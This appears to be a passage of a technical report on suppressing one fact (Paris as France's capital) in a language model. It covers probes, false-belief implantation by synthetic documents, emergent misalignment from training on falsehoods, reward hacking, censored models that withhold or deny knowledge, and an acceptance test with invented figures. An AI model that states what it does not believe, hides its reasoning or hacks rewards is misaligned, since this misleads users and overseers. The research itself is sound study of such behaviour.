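
preference = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

so a positive value means that the model favours the truth. One of their questions asks for the capital of France, with Paris and Marseille as the answers. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 facts and varied the share of texts that gave the false version. With a tenth of the texts false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. With half false, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and with at least nine-tenths false, more than 55%. The share of unclear answers stayed between about 25 and 35% throughout, so the false texts mostly replaced one answer with another and did not make the models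 unsure.

This measure is less informative after a penalty, because the penalty acts directly on the probabilities used to calculate it. In the earlier squeezing example, the preference for Paris over Lyon falls from 1.25 to about −3.8 in five steps, but it would fall just as far in a model that had only learned not to write the word "Paris".

Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this problem, because the model answers with a letter. However, unlearned models can learn to avoid certain answer positions, as Gu, Du and colleagues found. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared under every letter, then averaged the results. Comparing the letters can also mislead when a model has learned to refuse. If it gives a refusal 99% of the probability, "A" 0.6% and "B" 0.2%, then "A" is three times as likely as "B", but the model almost never gives either answer. A developer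 should therefore also record the letters' total probability.

### Reading truth from activations

A truthfulness probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In one common version, the researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = average for true statements − average for false statements

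A new statement with activations a then gets the score σ(w · a), where values near 1 mean its activations resemble those of true statements. To test a penalised model, a developer could compare the scores for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". The model doesn't have to write either sentence, so a habit of avoiding the word "Paris" affects the result less.

But the probe may not measure truth in general. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a probe trained on one task generally failed on others. Probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better transfer between five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, but its probes missed sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user.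 Training one probe on all the types together fixed this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent truth direction only in more capable models, which is a reason to distrust probes on the small models common in unlearning research.

A probe's training examples can also make its results misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model is always supposed to give the true answer in those examples, the probe can't distinguish truth from "the answer I am supposed to give". Such a probe can later fail even though another linear probe could still recover the truth. After the model is penalized for answering "Paris", that answer is still true but no longer prescribed, so a probe with this flaw might score it as false even if the model still represents it as true.

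Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the small Llama 3 experiment with three false claims, compared average probe scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training, even with a newly fitted probe. Training on two neutral sets of conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. A lower score for Paris may therefore reflect a general narrowing of the gap between truths and falsehoods. The developer should fit a new probe after training and check it on unrelated facts, such as the capitals of countries outside Europe.

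### Relying on the fact elsewhere

A more demanding test is to ask the model a question whose answer depends on the fact, without mentioning the fact. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that believed the claim should budget for ovens wearing out sooner. Similarly, a developer might test whether a model believes Lyon is the French capital by asking how many foreign diplomats live there.

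A model can do this kind of reasoning while only pretending to believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a subtler mismatch. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and tested claims that people believed in the characters' time but that are now known to be false.

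Ordinary fine-tuning on answers written in character made the model sound convincing, but it stood by the false claims only 14.2% of the time when challenged. Probe scores rose by just 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A longer procedure trained the model on a description of the character's worldview and then on the character's self-reflections. After this training, the model stood by the claims 62.3% of the time when challenged and used them in 70.1% of reasoning tasks. An observer who saw only this behaviour would probably have concluded that the model believed the claims, but probe scores rose by only 0.12.

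Such tests become even less useful when they are used as training signals. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B treat any claim in a special part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without mentioning its source. The model mentioned the source less often, but they caution that it may only have learned not to mention it. They therefore also decoded words from the model's intermediate activations. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual when the original model dealt with a false claim, but in the trained models they were about as rare as for true facts. A developer who rewards a penalised model for passing a belief test would likewise need a separate test to judge the result.

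Scoring rules designed for false claims can also fail when the model declines to answer. Slocum and colleagues' grader skipped replies that didn't reveal which version of a fact the model was using. If a penalised model declined 95 of 100 questions, its belief score would depend only on the other five replies.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth by its generality (tested with related tasks), robustness (tested with challenges) and internal representation (tested with activations). They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some concerned events just before or after the model's training data ended, some were subtle technical errors, and others contradicted basic knowledge.

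| Method | Used in related tasks | Kept when challenged | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often abandoned | Usually true |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely true |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Usually | Usually, except for basic facts | Usually true, except for basic facts |

To test prompting, the researchers had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the best one. The prompted model applied the false claim in its work but often dropped it after a few turns of debate. Probes still scored the claim as true, so such a score does not guarantee that a belief is stable.

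AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, had trouble with claims more complex than a link between two names. Slocum and colleagues broke each story into single-sentence edits. Short sentences lost the context that connected the story's details, while longer ones introduced noise, because AlphaEdit reads the subject from activations that also reflect the preceding words. It often implanted one detail without the rest. Adding more versions of each sentence did not reliably help. AlphaEdit would probably do better at changing the French capital to Lyon, which is a much simpler edit, though earlier tests found that its edits rarely carried over to implied facts.

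Synthetic document finetuning did better largely because its documents were varied. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect reasoning. Consistency between documents and clear statements of the claim also helped, while realistic style mattered much less. Training on conversations worked as well as training on documents, but only if the model learned from the user's messages as well as the assistant's. An output penalty acts only on the model's own replies and provides no varied texts that connect a new belief to others, so it is unlikely to implant a belief as deeply as synthetic documents do.

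Qwen3-32B kept the implanted beliefs about equally often whether it answered at once or reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile, as "Lyon is the capital of France" would be. A false claim's probability before training predicted fairly well whether implanting it would succeed, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, common and concrete facts shifted the most, but that experiment measured only the preference between two answers, which may change before the rest of a model's knowledge does.

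In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to separate truth from falsehood, and included some of the implanted claims in the training examples. On held-out claims, the probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the end of the training data. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes identified, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe may have picked up traces of that style.

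Even when it works, the method can cause collateral damage. Early versions made the model bring up the implanted claim in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a marker before each synthetic document reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger found that models each trained on one false fact largely lost the ability to say whether people, places and things were real or invented, although their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

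### When a model states what it does not believe

*Knowingly Wrong* examines what happens when training changes a model's statements more than its beliefs. Earlier research found that training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether training on harmless falsehoods could have the same effect.

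The researchers collected questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times to make them worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, one model gave answers ranging from Madrid at the lowest level to floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level, and on correct answers as a control.

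In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The same pattern appeared in the other three subjects. The less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley test questions and above 0.7 on the AISI test questions. General knowledge scores changed little, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

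After training, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice questions. Probes separated the trained falsehoods from the truth less clearly as the answers became more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among these three results internal inconsistency, and propose it as the source of the misalignment.

#### Changing one fact at a time

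The second experiment is closer to suppressing a single fact. The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 whose true version the original model clearly believed. For each, they trained a model on answers to questions that touched on the fact in different ways. In one false version, Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The related questions included requests for a school newsletter article and for advice about using a phone in Paris.

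They measured how much of the true belief survived as

surviving belief = (average probe score for true statements − average for false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A large positive value means the activations still favour the truth, and a negative value means they favour the implanted falsehood. All the models asserted the false version, but those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions.

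The researchers also compared two ways of teaching each falsehood. In the "instructed" version, they told the model that wrote the training answers to answer incorrectly and never admit it. In the "immersive" version, they gave it a description of a world where the claim was true, including the consequences. They removed both prompts before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

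The immersive data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It did so for all 12 on the Betley questions, but on the AISI questions the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria. For a few facts, the difference in misalignment was close to zero. The immersive data also left most models with a negative surviving belief, meaning that the false claim had largely replaced the true one.

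A developer could not have identified the riskier data by screening for harmful content. Two automatic filters flagged no more than about 2% of any false-fact dataset, but at least 75% of datasets containing bad medical or financial advice. Measurements of character traits in the model's activations showed that the data were false but did not predict which version would cause more misalignment.

### Whether the disbelief causes the misalignment

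The probe results from the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Misalignment was highest with graded answers when the probe distinguished truth from the trained falsehoods least clearly, but highest with single facts when the probe still favoured the truth most strongly. Both results involve some disagreement inside the model, but they do not support a simple rule that misalignment arises when a probe shows that the original belief survives. Training on thousands of absurd answers may weaken the model's general representation of truth, as the small Llama 3 experiment suggests, while changing one fact leaves most of it intact.

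The evidence from single facts is also largely correlational and covers only 12 facts. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.77. Pluto was a clear exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted, and the figure of 0.96 appears to exclude it. A firmly held fact might also produce larger errors during training, and therefore larger weight changes, which could cause misalignment even if the surviving belief had no effect.

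Comparing the two versions of each falsehood comes closer to a causal test, because the false claim stays the same, but the texts still differ in other ways. A simple word-counting classifier distinguished instructed answers from immersive ones 89.3% of the time, though only 59.6% of the time for a fact it had not seen. The instructed answers also scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts the researchers checked this way. The model may therefore have learned something from the style of answers written under instructions to mislead. Even at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly with the immersive data, so belief can't account for the whole difference.

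Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that a model can become misaligned without a conflict between what it says and what it believes. The researchers also tested models made misaligned by training on narrow harmful data. In Llama 3.3 70B, probe scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, over five times the rise after ordinary role-play training, so these models now represented the harmful claims as more true. This rules out internal inconsistency as the only route to misalignment, but it does not refute Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' explanation, because harmful data may cause misalignment in a different way from harmless falsehoods.

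Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a reason to be cautious about the protection that a coherent story appears to give. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, such as ending a program before its tests run. A model that learns to do this can become broadly misaligned. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates.

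The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit programming tests. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Telling an ordinary model during this training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the increase. The documents influenced later training when they created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical positions, but they did not have the intended effect when they had to override an existing association.

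This experiment concerned a judgement about acceptable behaviour, so it doesn't directly test beliefs about facts. It does show that a model can pass tests for a belief and still not respond to later training in the way that belief would suggest. Replacing Paris with Lyon also means overriding an old association, and a model that passed every test might still react unexpectedly to further training.

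A better causal test would change how strongly the model still believes the true fact while keeping the training text the same, for example by altering the relevant activations during training. If misalignment fell along with that belief, the case that internal inconsistency causes the misalignment would be much stronger.

### False denial and silence

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only Qwen and Gemma models, all with supervised LoRA on question-and-answer pairs. They did not test synthetic document fine-tuning, DPO or full fine-tuning. They also did not train models to withhold or deflect, which they note is different from training them to contradict their beliefs. Their result therefore applies more directly to a model trained to deny that Paris is the capital of France than to one trained to say nothing about it.

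An output penalty resembles different ones of these cases depending on the answer it leaves in place. If the squeezing effect makes "Lyon" the most likely answer, the model will repeatedly assert a falsehood while possibly still believing the truth. This resembles the situation in *Knowingly Wrong*, although here the training examples supply no false answers. If the model instead learns to say "I can't discuss that", it makes no false claim about France.

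"I don't know" is a less obvious case because it avoids a false claim about France but makes one about the model itself if the model retains the answer. Training a model to give this reply about well-known facts could conceivably encourage dishonesty in the same way as training it to say "Lyon". A developer could compare all three replies using the same facts, amount of training and misalignment questions. Until someone does, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment is a poor basis for predicting the effects of silence.

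### Censored models in public use

Some models, including the censored Qwen3 models described earlier, already combine silence with false denial. To test them, Casademunt and colleagues wrote 960 questions on 12 politically sensitive subjects and selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, keeping 90 for their main tests. This selection makes the error rates much higher than a random sample would, but the models still answered some of the questions correctly. For example, when asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually gave a false account but occasionally gave an accurate one.

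The models could often recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answer and said another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking a model directly about its last answer was less reliable. Qwen3-32B called truthful answers inaccurate more often, and a smaller Qwen3 model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A model penalised for stating specific facts may be equally unreliable when asked whether it is hiding something.

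Probes supported the conclusion that knowledge of the truth remained in the models. The researchers trained the probes on unrelated statements, with the model instructed to be either accurate or inaccurate, and they still helped identify false answers on censored subjects. The probes did nearly as well as the smaller model's own judgement, but they did worse on Qwen3-32B.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between reasoning and answers in DeepSeek-R1. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects drawn from an archive of censored news. For 12 of them (1.9%), it returned an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the written reasoning contained words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China.

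Matching words is a crude way to detect suppression, since an answer can discuss a subject in different words. The service that delivers the model's replies also blocked some of them, so training may not explain every missing answer. The model's written reasoning isn't a direct record of its beliefs, but in these cases the model had evidently processed the subject before giving an answer that avoided it.

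Both studies provide good evidence that a model in public use can keep knowledge it usually withholds or denies. They provide little evidence about collateral damage, because neither compares a model before and after its censorship training. Some false answers could also come from false statements in the pretraining data, and the model might then partly believe them. A developer who applies a penalty can compare the trained model with the original, so the same tests could measure both how much knowledge remains and what else the training changed.

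## Reducing the damage and setting a pass mark

A developer can limit collateral damage by protecting related facts during training, making the weight update more selective, or choosing a less invasive way to stop the model from stating the targeted facts. None of these eliminates the risk, so the developer also has to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable.

### Retaining the facts closest to the target

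The usual protection is a retain set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes three kinds of neighbour that the set can include. For the Paris fact, direct neighbours would be closely connected things, such as the Louvre, and indirect neighbours would be similar countries, such as Italy. Syntactic neighbours share the sentence form, as in "What is the capital of Spain?" Earlier work cited in the paper found that performance dropped most on questions of the same form, which fits the overlap that Sondej and Yang measured between Paris and Madrid.

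Developers have used simple rules to find neighbours. To make a model forget a person, *Opt-Out* (2024) retained facts about ten other people whose popular Wikipedia pages linked to and from the target's page. The advantage of using neighbours instead of general text can be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced its neighbour set with general Wikipedia text, the average score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one training loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

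Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, keep the whole retain set but train on its closest examples more often. They run each retained example through the model once and measure how far its internal representation lies from those of the forget set. (Tracing each example's influence through gradients would be more direct, but Su and colleagues note that this scales poorly to large language models.) They then rank the N examples from closest to farthest and give the example with rank r a sampling weight of

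w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − r / (αN))

where α is the share of examples that get extra weight and β is the largest possible bonus. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and β = 3, the closest example has a weight of about 4, the 50th has 2.5, and all those from the 100th onwards have 1. The closest tenth then make up about 22% of the retained examples seen in training.

Xu and colleagues tested this weighting on Llama 3 8B, using reinforcement learning to stop it revealing facts about famous people. The original model scored 87.6 on neighbouring facts. After training with GRPO, the score was 65.3 without the weighting and 71.1 with it. With PPO, a related algorithm, the scores were 61.6 and 67.7. In both cases the weighting recovered about a quarter of the loss, while forgetting hardly changed. It added negligible computation. However, putting too much weight on neighbours weakened forgetting.

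With GRPO, however, the weighting mostly made up for damage from another part of the same method. That part flattens the model's predictions for the forgotten answers, and it had lowered the neighbour score from 70.4 to 65.3. The simpler starting method had scored 71.9. The parts were added one after another, so the results don't show what the weighting would do by itself.

The protection a retain set gives also has a theoretical limit. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse a simple classifier that trains on random answers for the forget set and correct answers for the retain set. In the long run, it agrees on every retained example with a model retrained without the forget set. On a new question, its score lacks the part of the retrained model's score that depends on the direction of the forgotten examples. If the retrained model gives 2.0, and 0.5 of that comes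 from this direction, the classifier gives 1.5. By analogy, a retain set that includes Madrid and Rome could protect both but not Lisbon. The proof covers a much simpler model than a language model, but Ko and colleagues saw something similar when retraining on failed questions moved the gaps elsewhere.

Dolgova and Stich conclude that the developer should also improve the answers used for the forget set. They train a small "teacher" model on nearby retained examples and use its predictions instead of random answers. In image classifiers, this brought the model much closer to a retrained one, especially near the forget set. Their experiments did not cover language models, but the closest equivalent for the Paris fact would be to train the model towards a suitable answer as well as penalising "Paris".

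### Removing shared directions from the update

A developer can't easily change how entangled a finished model's knowledge is, but can change which parts of it an update affects. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the method Sondej and Yang propose, works on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that seem to store most factual knowledge:

1. The method runs the forget set through the model and records the activations entering each MLP and the gradients coming back to it.
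2. It calculates the average of each and then the principal components, which are the directions in which the activations or gradients vary most across the texts.
3. On the next pass, it removes the average direction and the top 24 components from each activation, and the average direction and the top 36 components from each gradient.
4. It multiplies what is left of the two to get the weight update.
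5. After each pass through the forget set, it recalculates the components.

For an activation a′ whose average direction is already gone, the third step is

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · v_i) v_i

where v_i is the i-th principal component. The idea is that directions common to many texts represent general things, such as "capital city" or "an answer comes next", while the remainder is more specific to France. In the earlier example, cutting the activation and gradient similarities from 0.95 and 0.88 to 0.3 each would reduce the overlap between the Paris and Madrid updates from 0.84 to 0.09.

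Sondej and Yang got promising results on the capitals with a cruder version. They used the fact about Rome to find the rows and columns of a weight matrix most likely to cause damage, and left them out of the update for Paris. Disruption of the Madrid fact fell from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

Their main experiments suppressed hazardous facts about biology and computer security in Llama 3.1 8B. They stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and report that it disrupted general performance 30 times less than other methods. That difference reflects the stopping limits, since the other methods achieved almost nothing within 0.1% and the researchers let them continue to 3%. CIR was clearly more selective, but the researchers did not test its effect on related facts. Suppression within the 0.1% limit was also much harder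 to undo by later training. CIR took about one to two seconds per fact on a single GPU, not counting evaluation.

The 0.1% limit is very strict. For a model with a perplexity of 10, it allows a rise to only about 10.02. In Anand's experiment with 1,000 edits, the loss rose by about 7% with MEMIT and 47% with gentle LoRA. But the average loss over ordinary text may barely change when a model forgets a small group of facts. Suppose one word in 10,000 names a capital city, and training makes each correct name about 150 times less likely. The loss on those words rises by 5, but the average rises by only 0.0005, or about 0.02%, so the model could forget most capitals without reaching the limit.

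CIR would also need to be adjusted somewhat for a single fact. Sondej and Yang got the best results by calculating the components on the forget set itself, which covered many facts. If every text in the forget set stated that Paris is the capital of France, the shared directions would include the target fact, and CIR would protect it. The developer would probably have to calculate the components on sentences about many different capitals.

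When Sondej and Yang used CIR with a loss that penalised only the output, the model stopped recalling the answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. They saw this as a weakness and switched to a loss that disrupts the internal representation. A developer who only wants the model to stop stating the facts might prefer the output loss because it leaves that recognition intact. An easier precaution is to keep the training sentences short, which they found greatly reduced disruption.

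### Milder ways to keep a model quiet

Xu and colleagues also compared refusal training and a KL penalty with harsher methods. The first two columns measure word overlap with the correct answers, so the target score should be low and the neighbour score high.

| Training | Target facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Refusal examples | 58.7 | 77.9 | 63.6 |
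| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 66.1 | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 34.3 | 73.7 | 63.3 |
| Full method with GRPO | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Refusal training damaged neighbouring facts less than NPO did, but it also left far more of the target facts intact. An honest refusal also avoids a false claim about France, but the idea that this reduces the wider damage is only an inference. A developer who needs a replacement answer can at least train on texts that describe a coherent world.

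The KL penalty in these tests applied to the retained examples, where it should help most. It raised NPO's neighbour score by only 1.6 points and made forgetting slightly worse. It lowered the neighbour score for gradient ascent. A stronger penalty would probably protect more facts but leave more of the target in place, though this is an extrapolation because these runs only compared a KL penalty with none.

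Penalising fewer facts seems a sensible precaution, though the best evidence comes from adding facts rather than penalising them. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 new facts. The model answered 5.3% of facts less reliably after learning one new fact, 24.5% after ten and 14.8% after fifty. One new fact did the least harm, but the damage did not rise steadily with the number of facts. After ten, the model overused a few answers and gave "Alençon" 9,393 times.

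Training on one new fact reduced the number of refusals for lack of knowledge from 3,189 to 758, and training on ten reduced it to zero. Adding familiar facts to the training did not reliably prevent damage either. When Pletenev and colleagues combined one new fact with ten already familiar to the model, the share of less reliable answers rose from 5.3% to 11.8%.

The developer could also leave the weights alone and put an instruction in the prompt. This can still affect other answers, because the model reads the instruction before every question. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) tested IKE, which puts edits in the prompt, on three language models. The models changed 41 to 51% of their previously correct answers to unrelated questions. Many of the questions, such as naming a fruit that people can buy dried, had several good answers, so a changed answer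 was not necessarily wrong. IKE also adds whole examples to the prompt, so one short sentence about France might do less harm.

A filter on the output checks each finished answer and blocks it if it states the target fact. It can't damage the model's knowledge of Madrid or its confidence, because it changes neither the weights nor the prompt. How well a filter would work on a single fact needs testing. One that blocks the word "Paris" would also block answers about the Louvre, and would miss "the city where the Élysée Palace stands". A second language model could judge the meaning of each answer instead, but this would take more computation. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter or an instruction in the prompt, so both methods work only when the developer controls access.

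### Repairing confidence afterwards

If training has left the model too confident or not confident enough, the simplest repair is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same number T, which the developer chooses using questions with known answers:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A value of T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a value below 1 makes it more confident. Adjusting T takes almost no compute and works well when the model is overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount everywhere.

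Changing the temperature can't change which answer is most likely. After five penalty steps in the squeezing example, the probabilities were 0.91 for Lyon, 0.05 for Marseille, and 0.02 each for Paris and Versailles. At T = 2 they become 0.65, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, so Lyon still comes first. If the penalty has made Barcelona more likely than Madrid as the capital of Spain, no temperature will put Madrid back in first place.

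Rescaling also cannot restore a lost ranking of reliable and unreliable answers. In the earlier calibration example, the model was less accurate at a confidence of 0.90 than at 0.70. A rescaling that keeps the order could move these confidences to 0.826 and 0.824. The ECE would fall from 0.175 to about zero, because average confidence would match average accuracy. But the less accurate half would still rank first, so the AURC would stay at 0.227, and a developer who checked only the ECE would miss the problem.

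Qiu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on questions that models had answered wrongly, which is the hardest case for the method. They measured how closely a model's answer probabilities matched the answers people gave, with 1 as a perfect match. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 before temperature scaling and 0.02 after it, even when each question had its own temperature.

The paper's own method, SoftEdit, scored 0.95. For each question, it learns a small change to the model's last layer that produces a chosen set of probabilities, such as 0.34 for grapes and 0.33 each for bananas and apricots. It stores this change and applies it only when a new question is close to the stored one and a small language model classifies the two as paraphrases. The change can make the right answer the most probable one again, which temperature scaling can't do. The match was weaker on paraphrases, at 0.72, and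 24% of the model's answers to unrelated questions still changed.

After penalizing Paris, a developer could use SoftEdit to store a correction for each capital that the model now gets wrong. Nobody has tested this, and it would fix only the errors that the developer had found. If the penalty has disturbed the ranking of many answers, it is probably better to return to the original model and train again with more protection. Sondej and Yang found that repairing a damaged model was much harder than avoiding the damage.

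### An acceptance test for the Paris example

General benchmarks can also miss damage that appears only when a question follows text about the forgotten subject. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, which then scored 56.4% on MMLU. When they put a question about hazardous knowledge before each MMLU question, the score fell to 29.4%. The model could name the pigment that makes plants green, but after an introduction that mentioned biosecurity it replied "This is a saaaa". They reduced the problem by moving the model's activations for hazardous text towards those for ordinary text. The resulting model scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% when the hazardous-knowledge question came first.

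For the Paris fact, suppose the developer wants the model to decline to name the capital but keep all its other knowledge. The test needs five groups of questions:

- **Target** questions ask directly for the capital of France.
- **Paraphrases** include other wordings and other languages.
- **Implied** questions include which river runs through the French capital.
- **Associated** questions cover other capitals, other facts about France and other facts about Paris.
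- **Distant** questions have nothing to do with France. The developer asks them alone and again after a paragraph about the French government, and includes some about invented people, where the model should admit that it doesn't know.

The developer should drop any question that the original model answers incorrectly, except the questions about invented people. The test also needs a control copy, trained for the same number of steps on the same questions, but towards the original model's own answers. If this copy also no longer answers correctly about Madrid, the fine-tuning itself caused the error, not the penalty. The copy with matched random noise described earlier can serve as a second control.

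The figures in this table are invented, and the pass marks are only illustrations. A developer of a medical system would need stricter ones.

| Questions and measure | Control | Penalised model | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Target: names Paris | 100% | 0% | At most 1% | Pass |
| Target: names another city | 0% | 0% | At most 1% | Pass |
| Paraphrases: names Paris | 99% | 14% | At most 2% | Fail |
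| Implied: correct | 97% | 86% | At least 95% | Fail |
| Associated: correct | 98% | 79% | At least 96% | Fail |
| Distant: correct | 98% | 97% | At least 97% | Pass |
| Distant, after text about France: correct | 97% | 85% | At least 96% | Fail |
| Invented people: admits not knowing | 92% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| General benchmark: accuracy | 63% | 63% | At least 62% | Pass |
| Confidence on associated and distant questions: rise in AURC | 0.005 | 0.060 | At most 0.020 | Fail |

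This model never names Paris when asked directly, and its benchmark score is the same as the control's, so a developer who checked only those two results would release it. They would miss that it names the capital in some other languages, gets a fifth of the associated questions wrong and has become less reliable when it is most confident.

The model should have to pass every row, because an average would hide the failures. With 200 implied, 200 associated and 2,000 distant questions, the penalised model would answer 94.6% correctly overall, compared with 97.9% for the control. The 3.3-point drop looks minor, even though the model now gets many capitals wrong.

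The number of questions limits how strict the marks can be. If a model never names Paris in 300 independent answers, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With 30 answers, the limit would be about 10%. An accuracy of around 96% on 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the developer should test more questions after a narrow failure. A harmless model can also fail by chance. If it had an independent 5% chance of failing each of ten marks, it would have a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer should therefore run the control first and adjust any mark the control fails by chance, before looking at the penalised model's results.

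If the goal were removal, the implied row would need the answer key for removal given earlier. The other accuracy marks could stay the same, except those for any supporting facts the developer chose to remove.

Each failure in the table suggests a different change. The developer could add translations to the penalised examples, add more capitals to the retain set, and include ordinary questions that follow text about France. The next version needs new test questions, because the model may recover on the examples in the retain set but not on similar ones.
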